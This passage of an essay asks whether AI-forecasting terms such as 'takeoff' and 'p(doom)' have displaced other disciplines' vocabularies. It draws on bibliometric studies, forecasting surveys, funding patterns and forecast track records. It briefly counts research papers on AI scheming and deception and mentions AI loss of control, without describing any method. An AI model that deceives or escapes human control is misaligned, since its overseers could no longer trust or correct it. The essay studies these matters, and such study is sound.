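AI ethics is the study of harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. It is a good place to look for displacement, because its researchers publish at many of the same conferences as AI safety researchers and have a developed vocabulary of their own.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, only 609 (9.5%) matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also mapped co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community.

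Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but some of their other numbers suggest a less dramatic split. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched both keyword lists somewhere in their work. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few well-connected people hold the two communities together, with the top 1% of authors lying on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the general shape of the network, in which some authors have far more co-authors than others. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

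They chose co-authorship over citations because it shows direct collaboration, but they acknowledge that people who never write together may still read each other's work. Their study therefore can't show whether ideas or words pass mainly in one direction.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, compared the growth of AI safety and AI ethics research. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, at 6.0%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. At the machine-learning and language-processing conferences alone, the gap in 2025 was wider, with safety at 6.4% and ethics at 4.2%.

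These figures depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition based on the risks that leading AI companies say they will act on, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Roytburg and Miller also counted work on robustness and explainability. Under either definition, more safety papers need not mean more use of rationalist terms such as "takeoff". Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, 72% were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 14 were mainly about scheming and deception, and 6 about strategy and forecasting.

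AI ethics has also kept its own terms. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focused on race, of which 245 described racial harm in the vocabulary of ethics and only 3 used any safety vocabulary. Papers used ethics vocabulary even when the harm came from safety measures, such as toxicity filters that disadvantage speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro see this as evidence that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people. It is also evidence against the displacement of ethics terms, because researchers who could have called their subject "safety", and perhaps benefited from the word's popularity, mostly did not. Ethics terms have not spread far into safety research either, since only 8.8% of safety papers used them.

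Safety and ethics researchers thus mostly use different terms, which would fit a fractionated or an enforced trading zone. But a trading zone also requires cooperation, and these two groups don't cooperate much.

### Who answers forecasting surveys

Forecasting is a different setting because the AI safety community helped to build it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes four channels through which the community produces knowledge and passes on its ideas: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), research papers, prize competitions and AI forecasting. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, likewise describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. If that is right, their terms should be common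 in forecasting, and hearing them there is weak evidence that they have spread to other fields such as economics.

The makeup of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, shows how far forecasters include other disciplines. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, surveys the panel every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists computer scientists, economists and technologists as the experts whose views the institute wants to map. The 277 experts who answered the survey on AI in science and medicine included 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

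The panel therefore included about as many economists as computer scientists. Historians and security scholars had no groups of their own, though some security scholars may have been among the think-tank staff. The survey also included 58 superforecasters, who need not belong to any of these disciplines.

The questions lean more towards AI researchers than the membership does. Some experts believe that AI improving AI will cause an "explosion of AI capabilities", an idea descended from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that the institute designed the questions in its wave on AI research to get forecasts about that mechanism. They covered hiring and the building of very large data centres, among other things. An economist can forecast hiring at AI companies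 without believing in an explosion or using special vocabulary, but the theory helped determine which numbers the panel had to forecast, and an economist starting from a theory of wages or trade might have picked others.

By the eighth wave, the survey questions used these terms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes asking panelists about "AGI timelines" and METR's time horizon. The same wave included a question about AI's overall impact on human society, which is relevant to almost any discipline. To judge how far one field's terms dominate, someone would have to record which field the terms and measurements in each question came from, across every wave.

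Readers can sometimes get the Forecasting Research Institute to change its wording. In a comment on its Effective Altruism Forum post *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected to how the institute had presented one result. The question had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, not how likely a given kind of progress was. To its credit, the institute revised both the report and the post. But the critics were already active on the forum, and a labour historian with a similar objection might not know where to post it.

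### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is a better test of whether forecasters' language has reached officials, because governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a machine-learning researcher. The writers include staff of Epoch AI, Forethought and Apollo Research, which all work on AI forecasting or safety, but also people from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the British think tank Demos. The senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. The contributors' list gives employers rather than disciplines, so it does not show how many historians, if any, took part.

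The glossary has many machine-learning terms, including "compute", "scaling laws" and "benchmark", and it defines "alignment", "misalignment" and "artificial general intelligence". But it has no entry for "timelines", "takeoff", "p(doom)", "instrumental convergence" or "transformative AI". It does include "comparative advantage" and "AI exposure" (how far AI could affect an occupation) from economics, and "offence-defence balance" from security studies.

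Bengio and colleagues may have used terms that are missing from their glossary, since a glossary leaves out whatever its writers think readers already know. But they discuss takeoff in ordinary language. Progress by 2030, they write, could slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. An official could understand the forecasters' concern from that without knowing their terms. Here machine-learning vocabulary looks much more established than rationalist vocabulary, apart from "alignment".

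The report's scope is stronger evidence of dominance. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable AI. Specialists in the other subjects can keep their own vocabulary and still lose their place in an influential document. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to complement a new United Nations scientific panel with a broader remit. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that panel's findings cover seven areas, including economics, human rights and culture. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Dividing the work between the two bodies is reasonable, but if officials treat only one of them as being about "safety", the division also affects which harms seem urgent.

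### Law, economics and security

Lawyers have kept their own definition of at least one important term. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that arise from how AI changes people's behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what AI can do. They note that the European Union's AI Act uses the phrase differently, for a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The two meanings are close to opposites, and a lawyer advising a company has to use the one in the Act. But legislators borrowed part of that definition from machine-learning researchers, who describe models in terms of "capabilities".

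Some forecasting terms have reached research papers in economics. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which also has "transformative AI" in its subtitle, breaks p(doom) into four component probabilities and chooses values for them to match figures that well-known people have given, from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. These figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. The paper also examines how much a social planner, the imaginary decision-maker of many economic models, would pay to reduce p(doom) to zero. It applies a question from economics to a number from AI forecasters, which is closer to mixing the two fields' vocabularies than to replacing one with the other.

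*Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) looks at economics more broadly, using titles and abstracts from leading economics and finance journals to build a list of topics. AI has a count of 495, compared with 543 for health economics, 1,400 for gender economics and 1,896 for intergenerational mobility. The words that mark the AI topic include "artificial intelligence", "human machine" and "machine learning", but no rationalist terms. These are only the topic's most characteristic words, so they could easily miss a few dozen papers about timelines, but they give no sign that forecasting vocabulary has taken over.

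To gauge opinions about AI, the study also collected replies from Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum where economists gossip and argue. These replies would also suit the language test, because economists there have no AI researchers or funders to impress.

For security, the closest evidence concerns whether its terms have spread into computer science, rather than the reverse. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) compared computer-science titles and abstracts before and after 2018, when governments were becoming warier of research with China. A set of "dual-use" terms, for technology with both civilian and military uses, became 86% more common worldwide on average and 122% more common in papers with Chinese affiliations. This is weak evidence that computer scientists are starting to talk like security scholars. The terms include "adversarial", which in machine learning often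 describes inputs designed to fool a model, not hostile states. The paper attributes the worldwide increase to growth in fields such as remote sensing, autonomous systems and adversarial machine learning, which use these terms for their own subject matter.

AI companies have also taken up other people's words. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) traced the word "policy" in OpenAI's publications and web articles. In 2017 and 2018 it usually had its technical meaning in reinforcement learning, the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Later, as OpenAI wrote more about governance, phrases closer to the language of officials became common, such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals". Meanwhile "safety", the company's preferred word for AI risks, came to cover neighbouring concerns, and its use rose fivefold in 2023–2024.

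### The missing counts

The evidence that these terms dominate thus comes mostly from places set up to forecast AI or assess its risks. The few available studies of wider scholarship show that ethics researchers and economists write mainly in their own terms. But we can't conclude that the forecasters' terms have failed to spread, because researchers have mostly counted something other than those terms.

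*When AI Meets Science* (2026) studies how AI has spread across the disciplines. It finds relevant papers using a long list of terms that includes "neural network", "random forest" and "optical character recognition". By this measure, a historian who uses optical character recognition to read old newspapers counts as using AI vocabulary, while one who writes about takeoff and p(doom) may not. The list suits the study's purpose, but it can't measure the influence of AI forecasters.

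A study of biology offers a better example to follow. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) examined simulations in which many individuals, such as animals or cells, each follow their own rules. Ecologists mostly call these "individual-based models", while epidemiologists and cancer researchers tend to say "agent-based models". The study compared this difference in wording with who cited whom and who wrote for more than one subfield. Its method could not distinguish citations that built on earlier work from those that criticized it, a distinction that would matter a great deal in AI forecasting, where people often dispute each other's work.

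Researchers doing a similar study of AI forecasting would compare pairs of terms, such as "takeoff" and the economist's "returns to research", in journals from before and after 2023. They would record citations in both directions and read a sample to find out which were hostile. They would also need to check the words in context by hand, because several already had other meanings, and a simple word count would overstate the influence of AI forecasting. Historians draw timelines of the French Revolution, diplomats speak of non-aligned countries, and security scholars have long compared military capabilities. Economic historians have used "take-off" for the start of sustained growth since Walt Rostow popularised it around 1960.

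## Were the terms adopted under pressure or because they worked?

An economist who starts writing about "takeoff" may have found that the word describes something older terms missed, but may also have needed a grant, a dataset or a hearing from people who already used it. If pressure was at work, scholars who kept their own terms should have lost something they could not easily get elsewhere. People who use the new terms should forecast better than others, or notice important changes sooner, if the terms spread because they worked. Both explanations could be partly right, since a useful word could still owe its spread to a rich funder.

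### Research money

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for a large survey in which economists and others forecast how AI would affect the United States. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) offered experts $100 an hour for a questionnaire that took about eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 finished it, including 90 economists. About 97% therefore turned the offer down or ignored it, giving up perhaps $800 each, which most professors can afford to do.

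The funding also paid for forecasts made largely in economists' own terms. Respondents predicted growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the share of adults in the labour force, the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households, and total factor productivity, which is output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Several of the survey's designers are academic economists.

Refusing to use a funder's vocabulary is riskier for someone whose salary depends on this kind of grant. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of this money has to pass through a tiny number of advisers. The post is a job advertisement, so its author had a reason to stress how much each adviser matters.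 If the post is roughly right, though, a young researcher whom those advisers turn down has few other sources of funding within the field, while a professor of economic history can apply to a national research council.

There seems to be no public record of a funder making a grant depend on vocabulary. Even without such a condition, the terms can become common in a field if a funder supports people who already share its concerns and they hire others like themselves. Nobody has to change how they write. Distinguishing this from pressure would require comparing what the same researchers wrote before and after they received the money.

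### Data that companies hold

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is a clearer case of dependence. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says METR spent 11 weeks on the study, using internal data and staff interviews. METR measured progress with an internal index that combines scores from many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. The near-doubling in speed it reported depended partly on assumptions about how difficult the questions were, and other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

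An economist would particularly want to see that evidence, because a company can improve its models faster by buying more computers or by getting better at research, and only the second fits the feedback loop that forecasters associate with takeoff. Without the omitted material, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment about which of the two happened.

Lifland and colleagues nevertheless gave the report more weight than any other evidence when they revised their forecasts. Another of their methods extends Anthropic's graph of how much of its research and development work had reached various levels of automation. An outside economist might prefer to divide the work differently, but only Anthropic can reclassify it.

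Companies also hold most of the data on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its model Claude by the kind of work involved, and OpenAI has studied ChatGPT use similarly. Researchers quickly come to cite such figures as ordinary evidence. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on economically valuable work, cites both an Anthropic index report and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

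Sometimes a company changes its categories while forecasters are still using them. A survey by the website AI Digest, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in four areas, including persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, so nobody could score the forecasts.

Scholars need company data for some subjects but not others. Those who study jobs can use official records or surveys. Karger and colleagues describe work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who used Danish data and found falling employment among people early in their careers, but no strong link to whether their firms had adopted generative AI. Someone who wants to know how quickly Anthropic is automating its own research has no such alternative, and must either accept the company's terms of access or give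 up the question. That pressure is real, but it mostly spreads the company's measurements and categories, which a researcher could use without ever writing "takeoff" or "p(doom)".

### Who writes the questions

Forecasting tournaments have to turn vague ideas into questions that someone can later settle. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had brought many of the rationalists' worries to a wider public. One practical reason to name a judge is that AGI has no agreed test. But an economist might have named a statistical agency, and a historian might have doubted that one person could recognise such a change as it happened.

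The AI Digest survey leaned further towards one view of the future. Epoch AI describes it as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research causes a surge in abilities and then a range of dangers. About half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Anyone who expected AI's main effects to come from changes in schooling or family life could express very little of that view in their answers.

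Karger and colleagues gave economists a larger role but still built their scenarios around what AI can do. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses all freelance software engineers and can write Pulitzer-quality books. Respondents had to judge what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it that way, and choose the scenario that matched best overall, even if they expected some abilities to advance much faster than others. A policy paper from Anthropic, an AI company, was also among the works that prompted the policy questions.

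This framework did not determine the answers. Lifland and other forecasters spend much of their effort on how fast AI will improve, but Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it. They could find this only because they had asked about AI's abilities and its economic effects separately. A questionnaire built on one group's ideas can therefore produce evidence that the group has been concentrating on the less important disagreement.

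A scholar who dislikes the questions can leave them unanswered and lose almost nothing personally. The discipline may lose more, because its view will be missing from the numbers that journalists and officials quote. Organizers can let the people who disagree choose the questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in a small project on AI risk.

### Officials who want dates

On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified before a US Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management. Karger and colleagues presented their work at a seminar at the Congressional Budget Office, which projects the American economy decades ahead for Congress. Both forecasts have therefore reached people who write laws or advise on them.

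Officials have a good reason to ask when something will happen. As Karger and colleagues point out, if AI spreads slowly and unevenly, the best response may be to help particular workers retrain, whereas rapid automation of most work might require a new system of taxes and benefits. Knowing only that AI will be important doesn't help officials much in choosing between these policies.

Government demand for forecasts favours people who are willing to give numbers. A historian who thinks no honest probability is available may be right but still be less useful to an official drafting a budget. The demand seems to push scholars towards forecasts in general. Budget offices wanted numbers about distant years long before the term p(doom) existed, and economists, who were already used to forecasting, can give them a growth rate. The demand would push scholars towards rationalist terms only if officials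 began to ask for timelines or p(doom) by name, and neither the testimony nor the seminar is enough to show that they have.

### Eugenics, safety and an empty field

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres believe that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also say the movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

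On this account, the terms spread because wealthy people with a particular ideal of the future paid for them, and because the terms made a private ambition sound as if it served everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as explaining how AGI became a dominant goal. The criticism therefore applies to the goal as well as the vocabulary, since people who argue over whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2040 have already accepted AGI as the subject of the debate.

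The historical part of the argument does little to show that the terms are bad. Francis Galton, who coined "eugenics", also gave statisticians the term "regression", and economists run regressions every day without sharing his aims. The charge about accountability is stronger. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can then work out what safe operation would mean. It is much harder to say what test a system has failed when it is supposed to do everything. A company can then talk at length about keeping humanity safe while a person its model has wrongly described as a criminal has nobody to complain to. OpenAI's growing use of "safety", described in an earlier section, is consistent with this charge, but also with its staff having become more worried.

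In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. A category this broad may help explain why so many people in Silicon Valley take AGI seriously, but it is much less useful for explaining why some terms caught on among scholars and others did not.

Defenders can also reply that the rationalists had to name the ideas they were working on because they studied the subject when hardly anyone else did. When Yudkowsky wrote about AI as a global risk in 2006, few economists or political scientists were publishing on machines that might escape human control.

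*Economics Imperialism* (2009), by the philosopher Uskali Mäki, gives a way to judge this reply. It discusses economists who explain things like marriage and crime, which other social scientists had studied before them. Mäki calls this imperialism only if another discipline already occupies the territory, and mere expansion otherwise. His standard for occupation is low, since a discipline only needs to have taken on the task of explaining something, even if it has never succeeded or even tried.

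By this standard, "p(doom)" and "instrumental convergence" displaced little, because hardly any discipline had studied whether an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Economists, however, have long studied how machines affect wages and growth, and "takeoff" and "transformative AI" extend into that subject. Economists have a rival term, "explosive growth", for growth far above recent rates. Karger and colleagues describe a review by Trammell and Korinek of models in which AI automates both production and research, each feeds the other, and the growth rate keeps rising.

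Being first explains how a term got started, but not why people keep using it once economists arrive with theories of their own. They might keep it out of habit, because learning a new term takes effort, or because forecasts made with the old one have turned out well.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is one of the few places to look for a track record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on existential risks. The 169 participants forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another.

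The institute later checked the 38 of its 172 questions that had an answer, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and the domain experts 8.6%. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

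| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, though neither group did well. The experts may simply have been more optimistic about technology in general, rather than better informed about AI. They also expected more from climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured about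 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but neither beat two very simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The institute notes that the choice of questions favored these rules, since many were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the trend rule.

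Tournament participants who had forecast well were about as likely as others to expect a catastrophe by 2100. This makes it hard to use the tournament either to vindicate p(doom) or to dismiss it.

### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* is a better test of people who use the rationalist terms every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 with many dated predictions. They have since stressed that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and as of July 2026 they had raised that estimate to about 75%.

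The results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025, but the best model solved 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation rose more slowly than expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

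Some grades depend heavily on how they are calculated. METR's time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in the forecasters' central model but at 66% of the pace in their original published graph, which contained an error. The grade for how much AI speeds up research was low mostly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. A reply in a discussion at Second Thoughts makes the same point and adds that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

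*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, a scorecard on LessWrong, counts 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track. Only 14 of those 27 are confirmed, and another 22 of the 53 are either just emerging or not yet testable.

Lifland and colleagues then calculated that, if METR's report is right, AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which puts this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their formal model with the most aggressive assumptions had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. They published a list of possible reasons for the error and said they could not yet decide between them.

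This is a respectable record for a scenario that many people would have called science fiction in April 2025. The forecasters predicted that AI would begin to speed up AI research, and it apparently has. But they moved away from their original dates during 2025 and back towards them in 2026, so they don't deserve credit for having known all along.

### Adoption and growth

The AI Digest survey lets us compare forecasts of what AI can do with forecasts of what happens as a result. Most of its 421 participants had short timelines and serious worries about AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They made their forecasts around the start of 2025, for the end of that year.

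| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 matches a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
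| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They came very close on two benchmarks and missed Cybench by 20 points. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and their forecast of public concern was too high by a factor of three. Epoch AI's writer admits that the error on public concern looks like overestimating how much technology matters to people, which economists often accuse "technologists" of doing. But the revenue error went the other way, because customers were paying for AI much sooner than even these enthusiasts had expected.

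Productivity is harder to measure than revenue. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Later, in a different setting, Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who cite both results, add that even a doubling of coding speed would speed up AI research as a whole by much less, since researchers also have to wait for scarce computing power. The tools had improved by the time of the staff survey, but people can overstate their own gains, so the two results don't settle how much AI was helping.

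Forecasts for the whole economy are so far apart that most must be wrong. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects little change, and Karger and colleagues put his estimate at about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The economists in Karger and colleagues' own study gave a median forecast of 2.5% annual GDP growth, which is above most official projections but still an ordinary rate of growth. Even if AI advanced very rapidly, these economists expected only about 3.5% by mid-century, while the specialists from AI companies and policy institutes expected 5.3%.

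The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that some economists justified their caution by pointing to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Nobody will know for years whether they were right to apply these cases to AI. Some views may never be testable by waiting to see what happens. Yudkowsky's main expectation, also quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, is that growth will stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. A decade of unremarkable growth would be consistent with both his view and Acemoglu's forecast.

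### From good forecasts to good words

If the people who say "timelines" and "takeoff" turn out to be better forecasters, it might be because they follow AI closely, read the technical papers and know people in the companies. In that case, an economist who wants to forecast as well as they do could copy their reading habits without adopting their vocabulary.

So far, there is little evidence that the rationalist terms themselves improved forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected very capable machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. In the XPT, extending the current trend did as well as the forecasters, and that takes no special skill. It does require a trend to extend, though. Benchmarks provided the trends, and the idea of scaling gave people a reason to expect them to keep rising. Machine-learning vocabulary therefore has a better claim to have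 been adopted because it worked.

The case for "takeoff" is different. The word names the possibility that AI will improve faster once it helps with the research, which a straight trend line can't predict. People who had the word were looking for this acceleration, and they had asked METR's question years before METR could attempt an answer. But economists can state the same hypothesis in terms of returns to research. If a forecast gives the same probability when translated into those terms, its accuracy comes from the hypothesis. The word helped only if people without it would have been slower to ask the question.

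Researchers could test whether the terms help forecasters by giving two groups of economists the same data and questions, worded for one group in terms of takeoff and timelines and for the other in terms of research productivity and the cost of automating tasks. Any difference in accuracy would be evidence of the wording's effect. No existing tournament seems to have done anything like this.

The track record is also circular, because the terms influence which questions forecasters ask, and the questions determine who looks accurate. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey did best on the benchmark questions, which made up about half of the survey. They might have looked much less accurate in a survey with one benchmark question and ten questions about wages, court cases and school policy. They might also have done well, since their answers to the revenue question showed that they could be too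 cautious about what happens outside the laboratory.

### When a takeover is acceptable

Mäki does not think it is wrong in itself for one discipline to enter another's territory. Scientists rightly admire theories that explain many different things, and they can only find out how much a theory can explain by trying it on new cases. He therefore sets conditions for a good takeover instead of rejecting all takeovers. These conditions concern economics, but they also help with AI forecasting.

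The first requirement is that the newcomers discover a real common cause, which Mäki contrasts with merely deriving many results from the same formula. A borderline case is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which took the phrase "scaling law" from machine learning, where it describes how a model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow. In experiments with consulting, data-analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in AI models was associated with an 8% reduction in the time people needed. The paper then multiplies the share of tasks that AI could affect (19.9%) by the projected productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%), which gives about 20% higher productivity over ten years.

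That is nearly thirty times what Acemoglu's estimate adds up to over the same period. The figure depends heavily on the paper's assumption that automating all of those tasks is profitable. Acemoglu, in Karger and colleagues' summary, considers most of them either low in value or not yet reliably automatable. The experiments are useful evidence that better models help people work faster. But the borrowed term "law" suggests a regularity like the one in machine learning, which the evidence doesn't yet support. Firms may reorganise their work in ways that make the next 8% easier or harder to get, and no one has shown that the pattern would hold if they did.

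Mäki's second condition is about importance. A new theory may explain more kinds of things than an old one and still leave out what people care about most. He remarks that being able to explain tooth brushing and dish washing would not make up for economists losing a theory of famines and revolutions. A vocabulary with terms for dating every step towards superintelligence but none for describing who loses their income would have the same fault. Mäki also asks who gets to decide what is important: the researchers, the funders or the public. This question applies directly to AI forecasting. The public has little say where a few advisers direct most of the money and companies choose what to measure.

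The third condition is modesty: evidence in the social sciences rarely settles a dispute, so the newcomers should expect to be wrong and keep listening to their rivals. The AI Futures Project does rather well on this condition. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that their time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". The group also publishes its models, grades its own predictions and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A security scholar who thinks the whole approach is mistaken can at least find out exactly what the group claims.

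Mäki rejects outright a takeover in which newcomers present their theories and methods as superior and exclude the alternatives. Economists who calculate how much a society should pay to reduce p(doom) are not in this position, because they still have their own tools and can criticise the number they borrowed. It would be different if they could get a hearing on AI only by stating their timelines, and the people in charge treated a question about wages as a failure to understand the subject. The questionnaires come closer to this kind of exclusion than the forecasters' writing, because readers can argue with an essay, while respondents can only answer or skip a question about when Nick Bostrom will recognise AGI.

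Mäki also recalls the economist Ronald Coase's prediction that economists' successes in law, politics and sociology would not last. Coase argued that economists had done well in their own field partly because they could measure so much of it in money, and that they would lose this "measuring rod" in other fields. AI forecasters have benchmarks instead of prices. In the AI Digest survey, they did best when they could extend a trend in benchmark scores, and were much less sure of themselves when they had to guess what customers would buy or what voters would worry about.

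## What do economists gain and lose?

To put "transformative AI" into a model, economists have to say how much it would change something they can measure. A common choice is growth in world output of 30% a year, a threshold that Tom Davidson used in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. At that rate, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, which is closer to the recent average.

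A growth rate is much easier to use than Karnofsky's comparison with the Industrial Revolution, but it covers fewer outcomes. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) adopt his informal definition and divide it into "aligned" AI, which raises growth above 30%, and "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction. Karnofsky had also allowed for AI-based surveillance and weapons. An AI that kept one government in power forever might be transformative in his sense, but it would fit neither case if growth stayed low and people survived.

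### A new agenda for old subjects

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists: economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, international economic relations, the spread of information, human well-being, AI safety and the transition to transformative AI. Economists have studied most of these topics for generations, with AI safety the main exception. A version of the agenda appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, so it was also an attempt to interest them in economics.

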